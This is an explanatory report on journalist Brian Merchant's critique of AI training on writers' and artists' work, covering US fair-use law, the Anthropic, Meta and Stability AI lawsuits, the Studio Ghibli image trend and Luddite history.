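# Brian Merchant on AI training data, copyright and the lawsuits by authors, artists and newspapers

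## Who Brian Merchant is, how AI training uses other people's work, and what copyright law asks

Brian Merchant is an American technology journalist who writes about how new machines affect the people who have to work or compete with them. Much of his recent work concerns generative AI, software that companies train on large collections of existing work to produce text, images or sound. Merchant argues that AI companies took that work from writers, artists and journalists without asking or paying, and that employers now use the resulting products against the same people. Authors, artists and newspapers have sued in US courts for copyright infringement over the use of their work. Copyright law is much less suited to Merchant's complaint about employers and pay.

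### Merchant's career

Merchant comes from Sacramento, wrote and edited for Motherboard (Vice's technology site) and Gizmodo, and published a history of the iPhone, *The One Device*, in 2017. The Los Angeles Times hired him as its technology columnist in January 2023, with a start date of January 23, according to the hiring memo Roush (2023) printed in *LA Times hires Merchant as tech columnist*. On January 23, 2024, the paper laid him off along with its business editor and deputy business editor, as Roush (2024) reported in *Biz editor, deputy biz editor and tech columnist among LA Times layoffs*, in a round that cut more than a fifth of the newsroom.

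He then became journalist in residence at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, to examine the business models of AI firms, according to Talking Biz News. Since February 2025 he has reported full time for his own newsletter, *Blood in the Machine*. Its motto is "For everyone Silicon Valley is happening to," and it lists over 45,000 subscribers.

### His history of the Luddites

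The newsletter shares its name with his second book, *Blood in the Machine: The Origins of the Rebellion Against Big Tech* (2023). The book is a history of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s and whose name later became an insult for anyone who dislikes technology. In a Salon interview, *Rage against machine learning*, Merchant called himself "a proud Luddite" and said the book grew out of a 2014 article for Vice.

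By Merchant's account, many cloth workers in 1800 ran machines at home or in small shops and took breaks when they liked. He said on the 99% Invisible episode *Blood in the Machine* that they worked about thirty hours a week. Then entrepreneurs began to install wide frames, gig mills, shearing frames and power looms, which less skilled people, including children, could operate. Owners could therefore cut pay and move the work into factories under an overseer. What the workers hated most about that prospect was having to "stand at their command", as they put it.

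Before turning to machine breaking, the workers asked Parliament to enforce the old rules of the trade and to set a minimum wage or tax the machines. Parliament repealed the rules instead. Unions were illegal, so in 1811, starting around Nottingham, workers wrote to factory owners in the name of a mythical "Ned Ludd", told them how many offending machines they had, and set a deadline for taking them down. Many owners gave in. When an owner refused, the Luddites came at night with hammers and smashed the new machines but left the hand looms alone. The government sent in thousands of troops and made machine breaking a capital crime. After a failed assault on Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire, a young cloth finisher named George Mellor and his companions murdered a mill owner. The public lost sympathy for the Luddites, and the hangings of 1813 broke the movement.

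Two anecdotes from Merchant's interview with Current Affairs, *Why You Should Be a Luddite*, illustrate most of his argument. Edmund Cartwright, who invented the power loom, asked some weavers for advice on improving it, and they refused to touch it because they knew what it was for. The interviewer, Nathan Robinson, recalled from the book a machine that workers wanted but employers did not, which counted the threads in a piece of cloth so that workers could prove its quality. Merchant concluded that Luddism "is about questioning who machinery serves." He said in the same interview that artists might gladly contribute to a generative AI model if they had consented, been paid and known what it was for. He has since made this argument in a dispute with the novelist Stephen King.

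This history is quite trustworthy on its main point, which earlier historians support. Eric Hobsbawm called machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot", and Malcolm Thomis later wrote, in 1970, that attacks on machines did not necessarily imply hostility to machinery as such.

The vivid details in Merchant's account are less reliable. The Luddites kept few papers because breaking a machine could get a man hanged, and Victorian writers filled the gap. *The Centres of Yorkshire Luddism*, a website on the region's Luddites, traces how Frank Peel, who published the first history of the movement in 1880, recreated dialogue without giving sources and took one exchange at Rawfolds almost word for word from Charlotte Brontë's novel *Shirley*. Merchant builds his narrative around Mellor, and told Salon that one of Mellor's sayings, "The tendency's all one way", constantly echoes in his head.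 The saying may be genuine, but Victorian writers liked to supply conversational lines for Luddite leaders, so such lines are weak evidence. Merchant's picture of cottage life may also be too favourable. He grants that it was sometimes precarious, but the economic historian Charles Wilson thought underemployment was chronic in the eighteenth-century domestic trades.

Reviewers have mostly disputed the lessons Merchant draws from the Luddites. A New York Times review, which Business Standard reprinted as *The Luddites of Big Tech* in 2023, found him keen to portray violent revolutionaries as early trade unionists and noted how freely he describes factory owners in the language of Silicon Valley. Robert Bellafiore, in the Washington Free Beacon's *Learning From the Luddites*, asked why anyone should copy a movement that "lost handily", though he agreed with Merchant that the state's troops,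 rather than the merits of the machines, decided the outcome. Jennifer Delton, in *What Now, Humanist?*, praised "a superb history" but challenged Merchant's premise that the trouble lies in who controls a technology. She asked why a union would handle a technology better than a corporation if the trouble is the technology itself, as some of AI's own inventors fear.

Delton's question is serious for AI in general, but it has less force against Merchant's complaint about training data, because that complaint is about terms from the start, namely who agreed and who got paid. The AI dispute also differs from the Luddites' on this point. While a power loom contained nobody's cloth, a generative model cannot exist without the works used to train it, and somebody copies those works at several stages of making the model.

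### How a work becomes training data

A company can get a novel by buying the book and scanning it, paying the publisher for a license, or downloading a pirated file from a shadow library, a website such as LibGen that offers books without their owners' permission. The usual method for material that is already online is scraping, in which a program requests page after page, follows the links and saves what it receives, usually without asking the people who made the material. All of these methods leave the company with a complete copy on its disks.

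Engineers then clean the collection by removing menus, advertisements, page numbers, duplicates and material they judge to be poor. Saving the result creates another copy. Next, a program splits the text into tokens (whole words or fragments of words) and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. A novel of 100,000 words becomes about 130,000 tokens. The file no longer looks like prose, but anyone with the list can turn it back into the novel.

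Training then begins. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which start out roughly random. The software feeds in a stretch of the novel, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then computes a penalty, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 2.3 if $p$ was 0.1, and about 0.1 if $p$ was 0.9. The software adjusts all the parameters very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Image models train on pictures with captions. In the most common method, the software adds random noise to a picture and adjusts the parameters until the model gets better at removing it. In both cases the processors hold works in memory while they run, which may also count as copying. In *MAI v. Peak* (1993),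 a federal appeals court held that loading a program into a computer's memory makes a copy.

The finished model is a file of parameters, and nobody can open it and read the text of a book. Yet a model sometimes produces long passages nearly identical to works in its training data, which engineers and lawyers call regurgitation. This happens because each time a passage recurs in training, the adjustments to the parameters raise the probability of its exact wording. If the model gives each correct next token a probability of 0.9, the chance of getting 100 in a row is about 1 in 38,000. At 0.99 per token, it is better than 1 in 3. Users therefore can't extract a whole passage from most books, but a famous speech, or an article that hundreds of websites have reposted, may come back almost intact. Larger models tend to memorise more.

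People disagree about whether such a model is itself a copy of what it has memorised. Developers say its parameters hold statistical patterns. The legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann think those patterns can amount to a copy. They argue that a model "is not a magical portal" (quoted in BananaIP's *Generative AI Training and Copyright*), so a passage that comes out of it must have been in it. Copying also happens after training, because many chatbots fetch live web pages to answer questions.

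### Fair use and the three legal questions

US copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it. The owner need not be the person who made the work: a newspaper normally owns what its staff reporters write. Unless the company has permission, each of the copies described above is an infringement, or would be if no exception applied. The exception that AI companies rely on is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The company that invokes it has to prove it, and a judge weighs four factors together:

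1. The purpose of the copying. Commercial use counts against the copier. Use that adds a new purpose or meaning, which courts call "transformative", counts in favour.
2. The kind of work. Novels and paintings get stronger protection than factual writing.
3. How much the copier took, and whether it was the heart of the work.
4. Market harm, meaning the effect of the copying on the market for the original work or on its value.

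Copying whole works can be fair use. Google copied millions of whole books to build a search engine for their contents, and in 2015 an appeals court found that fair because the purpose was new and users saw only snippets. AI companies also copy whole works for training, mostly for commercial ends, which seems to count against them, but they argue that learning patterns from text is a new purpose in the same way. Their opponents reply that a search engine sends readers to the book, whereas a generative model can produce something to read in its place.

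That makes market harm the factor to watch, but two questions about what it covers are unsettled. The first is whether it includes lost licence fees. In 1994 an appeals court ruled against Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because the company could easily have bought a licence. By that logic, every licensing deal an AI company signs is evidence of a market that unlicensed training harms. The companies call this reasoning circular, because nobody owes a fee for fair use. The second question is whether a judge may count only sales lost to copies of a particular book, or also sales lost to large numbers of new, competing books that infringe nothing. Merchant's grievance about work and pay can be relevant in a copyright case only if judges may count those wider losses.

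The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress but cannot bind the courts, leaned towards the wider reading in a report on AI training. It took the unusual step of publishing the report as a "pre-publication version" in May 2025, one day after the Librarian of Congress was dismissed, as Mayer Brown noted in *United States Copyright Office Weighs in on Fair Use Defense* (2025). The Office also found that copyright may apply at several stages of developing and using AI, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Part 3 Pre-Publication Report on Generative AI*. The lawsuits therefore depend on three separate questions rather than just on whether AI training is legal, and a company can win on one and lose on another.

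One question is how the company obtained its copies. A scanned paperback and a LibGen download can supply the same text for training, but only the download comes from a pirated file. Lawyers disagree about whether a court should judge the download on its own or treat it as a step towards training, and a great deal of money depends on the answer. If the owner registered a work in time, the statute allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for that work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. At the $750 minimum, damages for 100,000 books would be $75 million.

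Another question is whether training is lawful when the copies were lawfully obtained. Jones Day's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025) puts this issue at the centre of the Office's report: whether developers need permission, or must pay, to use copyrighted works at all. Fair use matters mainly for this question.

The last question is whether the model's output infringes copyright. A court compares the output with the original and looks for substantial similarity in protected expression. Copyright does not cover ideas or a general style, so an imitation of Studio Ghibli's look is much harder to challenge than output that reproduces a newspaper article nearly word for word. The New York Times alleges that OpenAI's models have done the latter.

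## Books: the dispute with Stephen King and the authors' suits

### King's essay and Merchant's reply

In August 2023 the journalist and programmer Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Meta had trained its language model LLaMA on more than 170,000 books without the authors' permission. Two of those authors, Margaret Atwood and Stephen King, responded with essays in the same magazine, as Kirkus Reviews reported. Atwood was reminded of *The Stepford Wives*, in which men replace their wives with robot replicas. King was more relaxed. He recalled his own advice that nobody learns to write without reading a lot, and said AI programmers had apparently taken it (The Atlantic, 2023). He wrote that he would not forbid computers to learn from his stories, "not even if I could," a 
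passage reprinted in Government Technology's *What does Stephen King think about AI writing fiction?* He thought refusing would be as useless as Canute ordering back the tide, or a Luddite "hammering a steam loom to pieces."

Merchant, then the technology columnist of the Los Angeles Times, replied with a column called "What Stephen King — and nearly everyone else — gets wrong about AI and the Luddites". The core of his argument has four steps:

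1. The Luddites did not oppose progress or technology. Most were skilled technicians who worked on machines at home or in small shops.
2. They smashed certain machines because their bosses were using them to cut pay and move workers into factories.
3. Creative workers who are angry about AI today do not, for the most part, fear that it will become so good that they may as well quit.
4. They fear what bosses will do with it. For most working authors that fear is "economic, and it is existential" rather than philosophical.

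So a writer who objects to AI does resemble a Luddite, but King has the wrong idea of what a Luddite was.

The two historical steps are sound, as earlier historians of the movement also found. The steps about living writers are harder to check, and Merchant probably makes the writers' anger too uniform. The novelist Thea Lim found her own 2018 novel in one of the training sets. In *My Book Was Stolen by an AI Company*, Lim (2025) writes that authors on Instagram that autumn posted lists of their books that companies had used without permission, with captions about corporate greed or AI's water use. Much of that anger was about permission, regardless of what bosses might do later.

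King had also made a narrower point than the one Merchant attacked. He was writing about himself and arguing that resistance is futile. Showing that the Luddites liked machines does not answer that. Merchant did answer it in *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI*, a Scientific American podcast interview in which he called himself an admirer of King. He said that the Luddites got some wages raised and conditions improved in the first six months or so, and that the state then crushed them by force. If that is right, King's tide is a poor comparison, because a tide comes in without anyone using force.

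### Taking the work and cutting the pay

In defending writers, Merchant complains that AI companies took books without consent or payment, and that employers and clients use the resulting products to pay writers less. This report separates the two complaints, though Merchant does not word them that way, because either can be true without the other.

If an AI company licensed every book it used, at a price the authors liked, nobody could complain that it had taken their work, but a publisher could still use the model to avoid hiring a copywriter. A company copied King's novels without asking, but he will probably never lose a sale to a chatbot. The copywriter may lose her living, and if she is an employee, she probably owns no copyright in what she writes.

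Copyright law fits King's situation much better than hers. It lets the owner of a work sue whoever copied it, subject to fair use, but a worker has no claim under it merely because a machine now does her job. Lost income can enter a case only as market harm, and even then the money goes to the owners of the copied works.

Copyright is also an imperfect fit for Merchant's complaint about taking, because his concern is with labour. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991) the Supreme Court held that copyright rewards originality, and that hard work alone earns no protection. In court files unsealed in September 2026, a Microsoft director, Brent Hecht, nevertheless called the use of news articles for training potentially the "largest theft of labor in human history", as Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* reported. Hecht may not have been giving his own view, since TechSpot's *Microsoft exec says AI training might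 be the "largest labor theft"* treats the remark as a prediction of how people around the world would see language models.

Other unsealed files concern books. The author Nathan Bransford, summarising a Publishers Weekly report in *Court docs show OpenAI and Microsoft knew book copying was illegal* (2026), wrote that employees of OpenAI and Microsoft knew the copying was illegal and could harm authors. Employees' opinions don't determine whether the copying was illegal, but they can greatly increase the damages if a court finds infringement, because the highest statutory damages apply only when infringement is wilful.

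### Whether training is like reading

The most common reply to the complaint that books were taken is that a model only reads them. The political blogger Kevin Drum gave Merchant this reply in *ChatGPT can train itself on your book. Deal with it*, on Jabberwocking. He wrote that copyright stops people from copying a work and selling it, but does not stop a person or a computer from taking in a book to index it, summarise it or get better at a job.

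Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, had already made a fuller version of the case against the first authors' suits. In the summer of 2023 Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI, and Sarah Silverman, Christopher Golden and Richard Kadrey sued OpenAI and Meta. In Techdirt's *A Bunch Of Authors Sue OpenAI Claiming Copyright Infringement*, Masnick argued as follows:

- Training does not require copying a book, only reading it. If reading infringed, search engines would infringe too, and courts have ruled that they do not.
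- The authors' evidence was that ChatGPT could summarise their books. By that standard every school book report infringes.
- The authors also alleged that OpenAI used pirated books. That is a separate question, just as a musician who learned a genre from pirated songs does not infringe by writing new ones.

He concluded that the cases "seem doomed to fail".

Masnick's first point misdescribes training, because a company has to copy the whole book, usually several times, while a person can read a library book without copying it. Drum's version has the further problem that copying can infringe even when nobody sells the copy. The point about summaries has held up better. In February 2024 a federal judge dismissed the claim that everything ChatGPT writes infringes the books it was trained on.

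The stronger part of the analogy is that learning from a book serves a different purpose from reproducing it. The objection is mostly about scale. A novelist who has read a thousand thrillers may write one a year, whereas a company that has copied a hundred thousand can sell millions of customers the means to produce thrillers at once. The two judges who ruled in 2025 disagreed mainly about whether that difference matters legally.

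### Whether AI has to be good to cut pay

Drum's other objection concerned pay. He argued that bosses can use AI against writers only if it comes to perform as well as humans, so Merchant's distinction between fearing the technology and fearing the bosses does not hold.

A reader of Drum's blog replied that AI need not be as good, because it is so much cheaper. In a hypothetical example, a shop pays a copywriter $500 for product descriptions that bring in $600. A chatbot's descriptions are much worse and bring in only $250, but they cost $5. The shop clears $100 with the copywriter and $245 with the chatbot, so it will switch unless she drops her fee to about $355. She loses income either way. A believable threat to switch could be enough to make her lower her fee. Merchant made the same argument in the Scientific American interview, where he said that neither the machines of the 1810s nor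 generative AI were "quite there yet", but that owners could still use them as leverage to lower wages.

The Luddites' trades provide one good example and one doubtful one. A review of Merchant's book that Portside reposted describes "cut-ups", cheap stockings that manufacturers made by joining two pieces of cloth instead of knitting them whole. These were worse than proper stockings but flooded the market anyway. The review also says that a Lancashire weaver's weekly pay fell 44%, from 25 shillings in 1800 to 14 in 1811. But power looms were still rare in 1811, so most of that fall must have had other causes, such as wartime disruption of trade and too many people entering weaving.

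Drum is right about King, whose readers want a King novel and won't accept an imitation, but he is wrong about writers whose names the buyer never learns. Models have also improved a lot since 2023, and if they come to match human writers, bosses can use them against writers by Drum's own reasoning. Merchant's argument holds whether or not that happens. When an interviewer for the Carnegie Endowment asked Merchant in 2026 about the divide between critics who think AI is useless and those who think it is powerful, he doubted that the distinction was useful.

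### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In August 2024 Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on fair use on June 23, 2025. As Goodwin (2025), a law firm, explained, he judged three uses of the books separately:

- **Training.** Fair use. He called it "transformative - spectacularly so", in words that The Decoder's *Anthropic's $1.5B piracy settlement with book authors is a record loss* quotes.
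- **Scanning books that Anthropic had bought.** Also fair use.
- **Keeping pirated books in a permanent "central library".** Not fair use. Anthropic had copied and stored more than 7 million of them, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Wins Key Ruling on AI Training in Authors’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025), and Alsup ordered a trial on damages.

Masnick's view that piracy was a separate question had therefore prevailed, but it was now a very expensive question.

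The ruling on scanned books does the most damage to Merchant's complaint that AI companies take writers' work. Anthropic had spent many millions of dollars on print books, often used ones, and its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the company neither asked the authors nor paid them. Authors earn nothing from the sale of used books, so under Alsup's reasoning a company can train on a novel for the price of a second-hand paperback, without getting the novelist's consent or paying her.

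Anthropic agreed to settle before the trial. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave final approval on July 20, 2026, and said the deal provides "meaningful relief", as ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported. The company pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 listed works, or $3,109 each. Authors or publishers had claimed 91.3% of the works. The table compares the payment with what the statute allows.

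| Basis | Per work | For all 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum for ordinary infringement | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The settlement is about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. A trial was risky for both sides. Anthropic expected about $5 billion of revenue over the following year, according to Fortune (2025), so a large verdict could have bankrupted it. The authors could have ended up with a quarter of what they got.

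An author takes home far less than $3,109. An earlier account, Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, put the lawyers' share at a quarter, or $375 million. After the final approval, NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) put it at more than $100 million. That leaves about $2,330 to $2,900 a title, and an author who splits it evenly with a publisher gets roughly $1,200 to $1,450. Graeber, who had two books on the list, told NPR he was "much poorer for this settlement, ironically," because he had passed up so much work during the case.

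Many writers get nothing, because a book qualified only if it had an ISBN or an Amazon identifier and was registered in time with the US Copyright Office. London Freelance's *Authors due money from Anthropic ‘AI’* also warned that writers who had not kept the copyright in their work would not be paid. The list covers about one work for every fifteen pirated files, although duplicates explain part of that gap.

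Under the settlement, Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files, and authors keep the right to sue over Claude's output and anything the company does in future. The settlement sets no precedent. It compensates authors for piracy, which is only one form of the taking Merchant objects to, and it does not address pay.

### *Kadrey v. Meta* and competition from new books

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, decided the case that Kadrey, Silverman and eleven other authors had brought against Meta. Meta won too, but Chhabria's reasoning was much more favorable to authors.

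The judges disagreed about market harm. The authors suing Anthropic had argued that Claude would produce a mass of books competing with theirs. Alsup replied that they might as well complain about "training schoolchildren to write well", a comparison that Library Learning Space (2025) quotes. New books that copy nothing were, in his view, the kind of competition copyright is supposed to encourage. Chhabria thought the comparison was a bad one, because no schoolchild can turn out endless competing works in almost no time. He considered three kinds of harm:

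- **Regurgitation.** Meta's model could not reproduce more than about 50 words of any of the authors' books, so this came to nothing.
- **Lost licence fees for training.** He rejected this as circular, as the AI companies do.
- **Market dilution.** A model might flood the market with new books that infringe nothing but still take sales from the originals. He thought this could often be enough to defeat fair use, but the authors had barely argued it and had presented no real evidence.

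Chhabria stressed that his ruling applied only to the thirteen authors in the case. He also treated Meta's downloads from LibGen as a step towards training, whereas Alsup had treated Anthropic's pirated library as a separate use.

His account of who would suffer from dilution is close to Merchant's. He doubted that AI books would do much damage to sales of Agatha Christie, but thought they might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. King is in Christie's position, but most of the people Merchant wrote about are in that of the writer who might go unnoticed. Merchant's column came almost two years before either ruling, so it doesn't address the judges' disagreement. In June 2025 he told Wired that he saw "a new sort of ambient animosity towards the AI systems", according to Slashdot's *Has an AI Backlash Begun?*, but he was describing the public mood.

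Evidence of a flood has since become easier to find. A study covered in Rogelberg's *'They're likely to get squeezed'* (2026) found thousands of self-published books on Amazon that were at least half AI-generated. A plaintiff would still need to show that such books took sales from hers, and that training on copyrighted books caused the loss. The second is difficult to show because Meta's model would probably write thrillers just as well if the company had left out the thirteen authors' books and kept everyone else's.

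The copyright scholar Matthew Sag made this difficulty a general objection in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), calling dilution a speculative, collective harm and individual rights "a poor fit" for it. Authors Alliance, a group that supports wider access to authors' work, worries that the theory could be used beyond AI. It wrote in its brief, quoted in Kang's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it." If lawful competition can defeat fair use for AI companies, it could also defeat it for a human author who borrows fairly from earlier books. This seems a real drawback, but without the theory, US copyright has almost no way to take account of what happens to writers' pay.

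Both briefs went to Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including a proposed class action by book authors, led by the Authors Guild. According to Sag's *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, Stein was considering at the end of October 2026 whether training on books and news articles is fair use. The California rulings do not bind him. *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus* (Albanese, 2026) reported that more than 50 outside briefs had arrived by early November. Masnick has not changed his mind either. He wrote on Techdirt in September 2026 that training "absolutely is fair use" and agreed, rather unhappily, with a Justice Department brief that took the same position.

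### The objection to treating art as property

Some authors who dislike the AI companies, including Lim, still think the lawsuits are a mistake. Lim argues that copyright turns a novel into a commodity and puts writers on the side of corporations that profit by restricting access. She says shadow libraries mainly threaten publishers, since an author commonly gets about 10% of the money from a book sale, and that readers in poorer countries depend on pirated copies. In her view, a settlement gives individual authors a small sum and makes it normal for companies to carry on. "Authors are not special victims," she writes, and she groups them with everyone else whose work an employer sees as a cost that AI can cut. She would rather have governments own AI systems and pay artists a guaranteed income, with art held in common.

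The settlement supports much of this. Payment depended on ownership and registration, so a ghostwriter who did all the work on a book could get nothing while its publisher collected. But her alternative has a gap, which she partly admits when she quotes a warning that if data were put into common ownership, nothing would stop corporations from "sucking it all up". Authors who gave up their property claims now would lose the only thing that has made an AI company pay them, in return for a public income that few governments have offered. Ireland is an exception. In a pilot scheme that began in 2022, it paid about 2,000 artists, including writers, €325 a week.

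Lim's solidarity with other workers is close to Merchant's position. Merchant told Scientific American that Hollywood's striking writers and actors were more likely to succeed than the Luddites because they had unions. In September 2023 the screenwriters won a contract under which studios cannot treat AI output as source material, a rule that protects writers' credit and pay. They did not need a court ruling on fair use to get it. Novelists can't easily do the same, because most are independent contractors, whom US antitrust law generally prevents from bargaining together over pay.

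## Art: the Studio Ghibli images, the artists' suits and lost commissions

### The Ghibli images and Merchant's post

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT that was unusually good at imitating visual styles. Within hours people were posting pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese studio behind *My Neighbor Totoro* and *Spirited Away*, as 404 Media's *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is ‘Insult to Life Itself’* reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shared some, according to The Verge's *What AI anime memes tell us about the future of art and humanity*, and the White House posted one of a woman weeping during an immigration arrest. Fortune reported that OpenAI blocked requests for a living artist's style but allowed the styles of studios. Ghibli's co-founder, Hayao Miyazaki, is alive, and most people mean his style when they talk about Ghibli's,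 so the rule did little for him.

Merchant responded with a newsletter post called "OpenAI's Studio Ghibli meme factory is an insult to art itself". The essay *Does OpenAI's latest marketing stunt matter?* quotes him as writing that the AI giants are "eating away at the livelihoods and dignity of working artists". He also wrote that artists already experience this as a menace.

The Ghibli images are a better example of lost dignity than of lost livelihoods. People who turn a wedding photo into a Ghibli-style image aren't doing it instead of watching a Ghibli film. If anyone lost a sale, it was probably an illustrator who draws such portraits on commission.

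Merchant's post also quoted Reid Southen, a film concept artist, who described a different harm. Southen said the most copied styles end up seeming shoddy, through no fault of the originals. So much work imitates Pixar and DreamWorks that he now associates their look with "slop", the common word for low-quality AI output, and he feared the same for Ghibli. This is plausible, but it is one artist's reaction, and nobody seems to have measured whether audiences share it.

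A week later Merchant talked about the images with Nilay Patel on The Verge's podcast Decoder. They also discussed the economic pressure on artists, the ethics of using an image generator and possible ways to support creative work, according to Metacast's *What AI anime memes tell us about the future of art and humanity* (2025).

The title of Merchant's post adapts Miyazaki's remark, often quoted by critics of AI, that the technology is "an insult to life itself". He said it in a 2016 documentary, after developers showed him a computer-animated, zombie-like body writhing along the ground. It reminded him of a disabled friend who struggles to lift his arm for a high five. He was reacting to that animation, not to software that imitates his drawings, which barely existed then. He added that he would never want to use the technology in his own work, so it is reasonable to guess that he would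 dislike the memes, but the remark doesn't establish it.

### Replies to the post

The technology writer Max Read called Merchant's newsletter essential but found it hard to get worked up about a passing meme. In *Studio Ghibli in the age of AI reproduction*, Read (2025) compared Southen's point to Walter Benjamin's essay on mechanical reproduction, which argued that photography and lithography wore away the "aura" of individual artworks. AI might do the same to a style. But Benjamin cared more about what art would be used for once its aura had gone, and Read thought the White House picture showed what the Ghibli memes would be used for. He also noticed that many of the pictures looked more like generic anime than Ghibli's work.

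*Does OpenAI's latest marketing stunt matter?* agrees with Merchant about the insult and artists' losses, but calls the episode "ultimately a distraction". It points to AI companies' efforts to remove legal limits on training, often by arguing that China will otherwise pull ahead. Those priorities seem right. Earlier that month, OpenAI had urged the US government to protect training on copyrighted material as fair use, and that protection could affect far more artists than a meme.

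The columnist Gearoid Reidy was less sympathetic in the Deccan Herald's *Studio Ghibli AI trend sends us back to simpler times*. He accepted that artists had legitimate worries about their future employment but did not think creative work deserved special protection from automation. Merchant's case doesn't depend on creative work deserving special protection, since he has published similar complaints from translators and the Luddites he writes about were cloth workers.

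### Why nobody owns a style

Copyright does not cover a general style, but it can be hard to separate a picture's style from its details. In a 1987 case, Saul Steinberg sued Columbia Pictures over a film poster that resembled his New Yorker cover of a Manhattan street with the rest of the world shrunk behind it. He won, but the judge relied on matching details, such as the buildings and lettering, as well as the sketchy style. A poster of another city that borrowed only the style would probably have been lawful.

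This rule protects working artists too. Animators learn a studio's house style as part of the job, and illustrators sell Ghibli-style portraits without asking Ghibli. If the studio owned its look, it could stop both OpenAI and these artists. Big studios could also afford to enforce such rights much more easily than freelancers.

Legally, then, most of the complaint has to be about copying. Josh Weigensberg, a lawyer at Pryor Cashman, told Fortune that the pictures raise the question of whether OpenAI trained on Ghibli's films and, if so, whether it had a licence. OpenAI did not answer when asked whether it had one. In October 2025 a Japanese trade group that includes Ghibli asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission.

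Southen's worry about cheapening would be even harder to take to court. Courts have generally counted only losses to copies or competing works as market harm, and memes aren't a substitute for watching *Spirited Away*.

### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

In January 2023, long before the Ghibli images, three American artists, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the illustrators Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, filed a proposed class action over Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI had trained on pictures scraped from the web. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen’s copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026) lists Stability, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway AI as the defendants.

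The artists object to the copies that companies made for training, as the book authors do. They also make two bolder claims about the finished product:

- **The model is itself an infringing copy**, because it contains their pictures in a transformed form.
- **Distributing the model amounts to distributing their pictures.**

In October 2023 Judge William Orrick of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed nearly everything except Andersen's own claim against Stability. McKernan's and Ortiz's copyright claims failed because they had not registered their works. Seven more artists joined and the group filed a new complaint. In August 2024 Orrick dismissed several side claims but let the copyright claims go ahead, including both claims about the model. He found those two plausible, which at that stage means only that they could succeed if the facts turn out as alleged. Both depend on whether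 the model contains the artists' works in some form.

Stability's image model is too small to hold a usable copy of every picture it was trained on, which counts against the artists for most pictures. The company's chief executive once boasted that it had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. But two gigabytes spread over roughly two billion images is one byte each, enough to store a single letter.

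Stable Diffusion can memorise some of its training images, though. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 images that occurred most often in its training data, generated 500 pictures from each caption, and found about a hundred near-copies. So the claim that the model contains protected pictures is probably true of only a few heavily repeated ones. That would complicate a class action, because each artist might have to prove that the model had memorised her own work.

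Orrick granted most of Andersen's request for more time, which pushed the hearing on summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) from November 4, 2026 to February 17, 2027. By then, four years after the artists sued, he will still not have ruled on whether training on their pictures was fair use.

The film studios' suit depends much less on what is inside a model. In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney and filled their complaint with its pictures of Darth Vader, Shrek, the Minions and other characters, set beside the originals. Copyright protects a distinctive character as well as a particular drawing of it, so the studios can use the output as evidence without proving that the model stores anything. Southen had helped make this kind of evidence public in January 2024, when he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney could produce near-copies of film frames,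 sometimes from prompts that named no film.

The studios therefore have a stronger claim than most of the artists, but a win for them may do little to help the people Merchant writes about. Studios normally own what their employees draw. If Disney won, it could charge Midjourney a licence fee without sharing any of it with its animators, and it could still use an image generator and employ fewer of them.

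Merchant seems to have written little about either suit. Most of his work on visual art is about jobs.

### The artists' accounts of lost work

In 2025 Merchant asked workers to write to him about how AI had affected their jobs, and he published the replies by trade in a series called "AI Killed My Job". The instalment on visual artists, illustrators and graphic designers, "Artists are losing work, wages, and hope as bosses and clients embrace AI", appeared on September 16, according to his newsletter's front page. It covered the use of AI to lower wages and make work worse, as well as to replace it.

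Testimony like this is good evidence of how the harm happens, but it can't reliably show how common the harm is. An artist can describe a client who used to pay for a sketch and now sends an AI picture to clean up for less, a change that wage statistics would probably miss. But people whose work has not changed have little reason to answer a call for stories about lost jobs, and readers of a newsletter named after the Luddites are not a random sample. An artist who loses commissions also can't always tell whether the client turned to AI or just had less money.

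A survey of 378 professional visual artists, most of them in the United States, gives at least some numbers. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, recruited the artists between October 2025 and January 2026 and checked the portfolios or other credentials of those who came through social media. Their main findings on work and pay were:

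| Question | Worse | Better or unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on income | 54% lower | 43% neutral |
| Effect on the individual's negotiating power | 57% lower | 6% higher |
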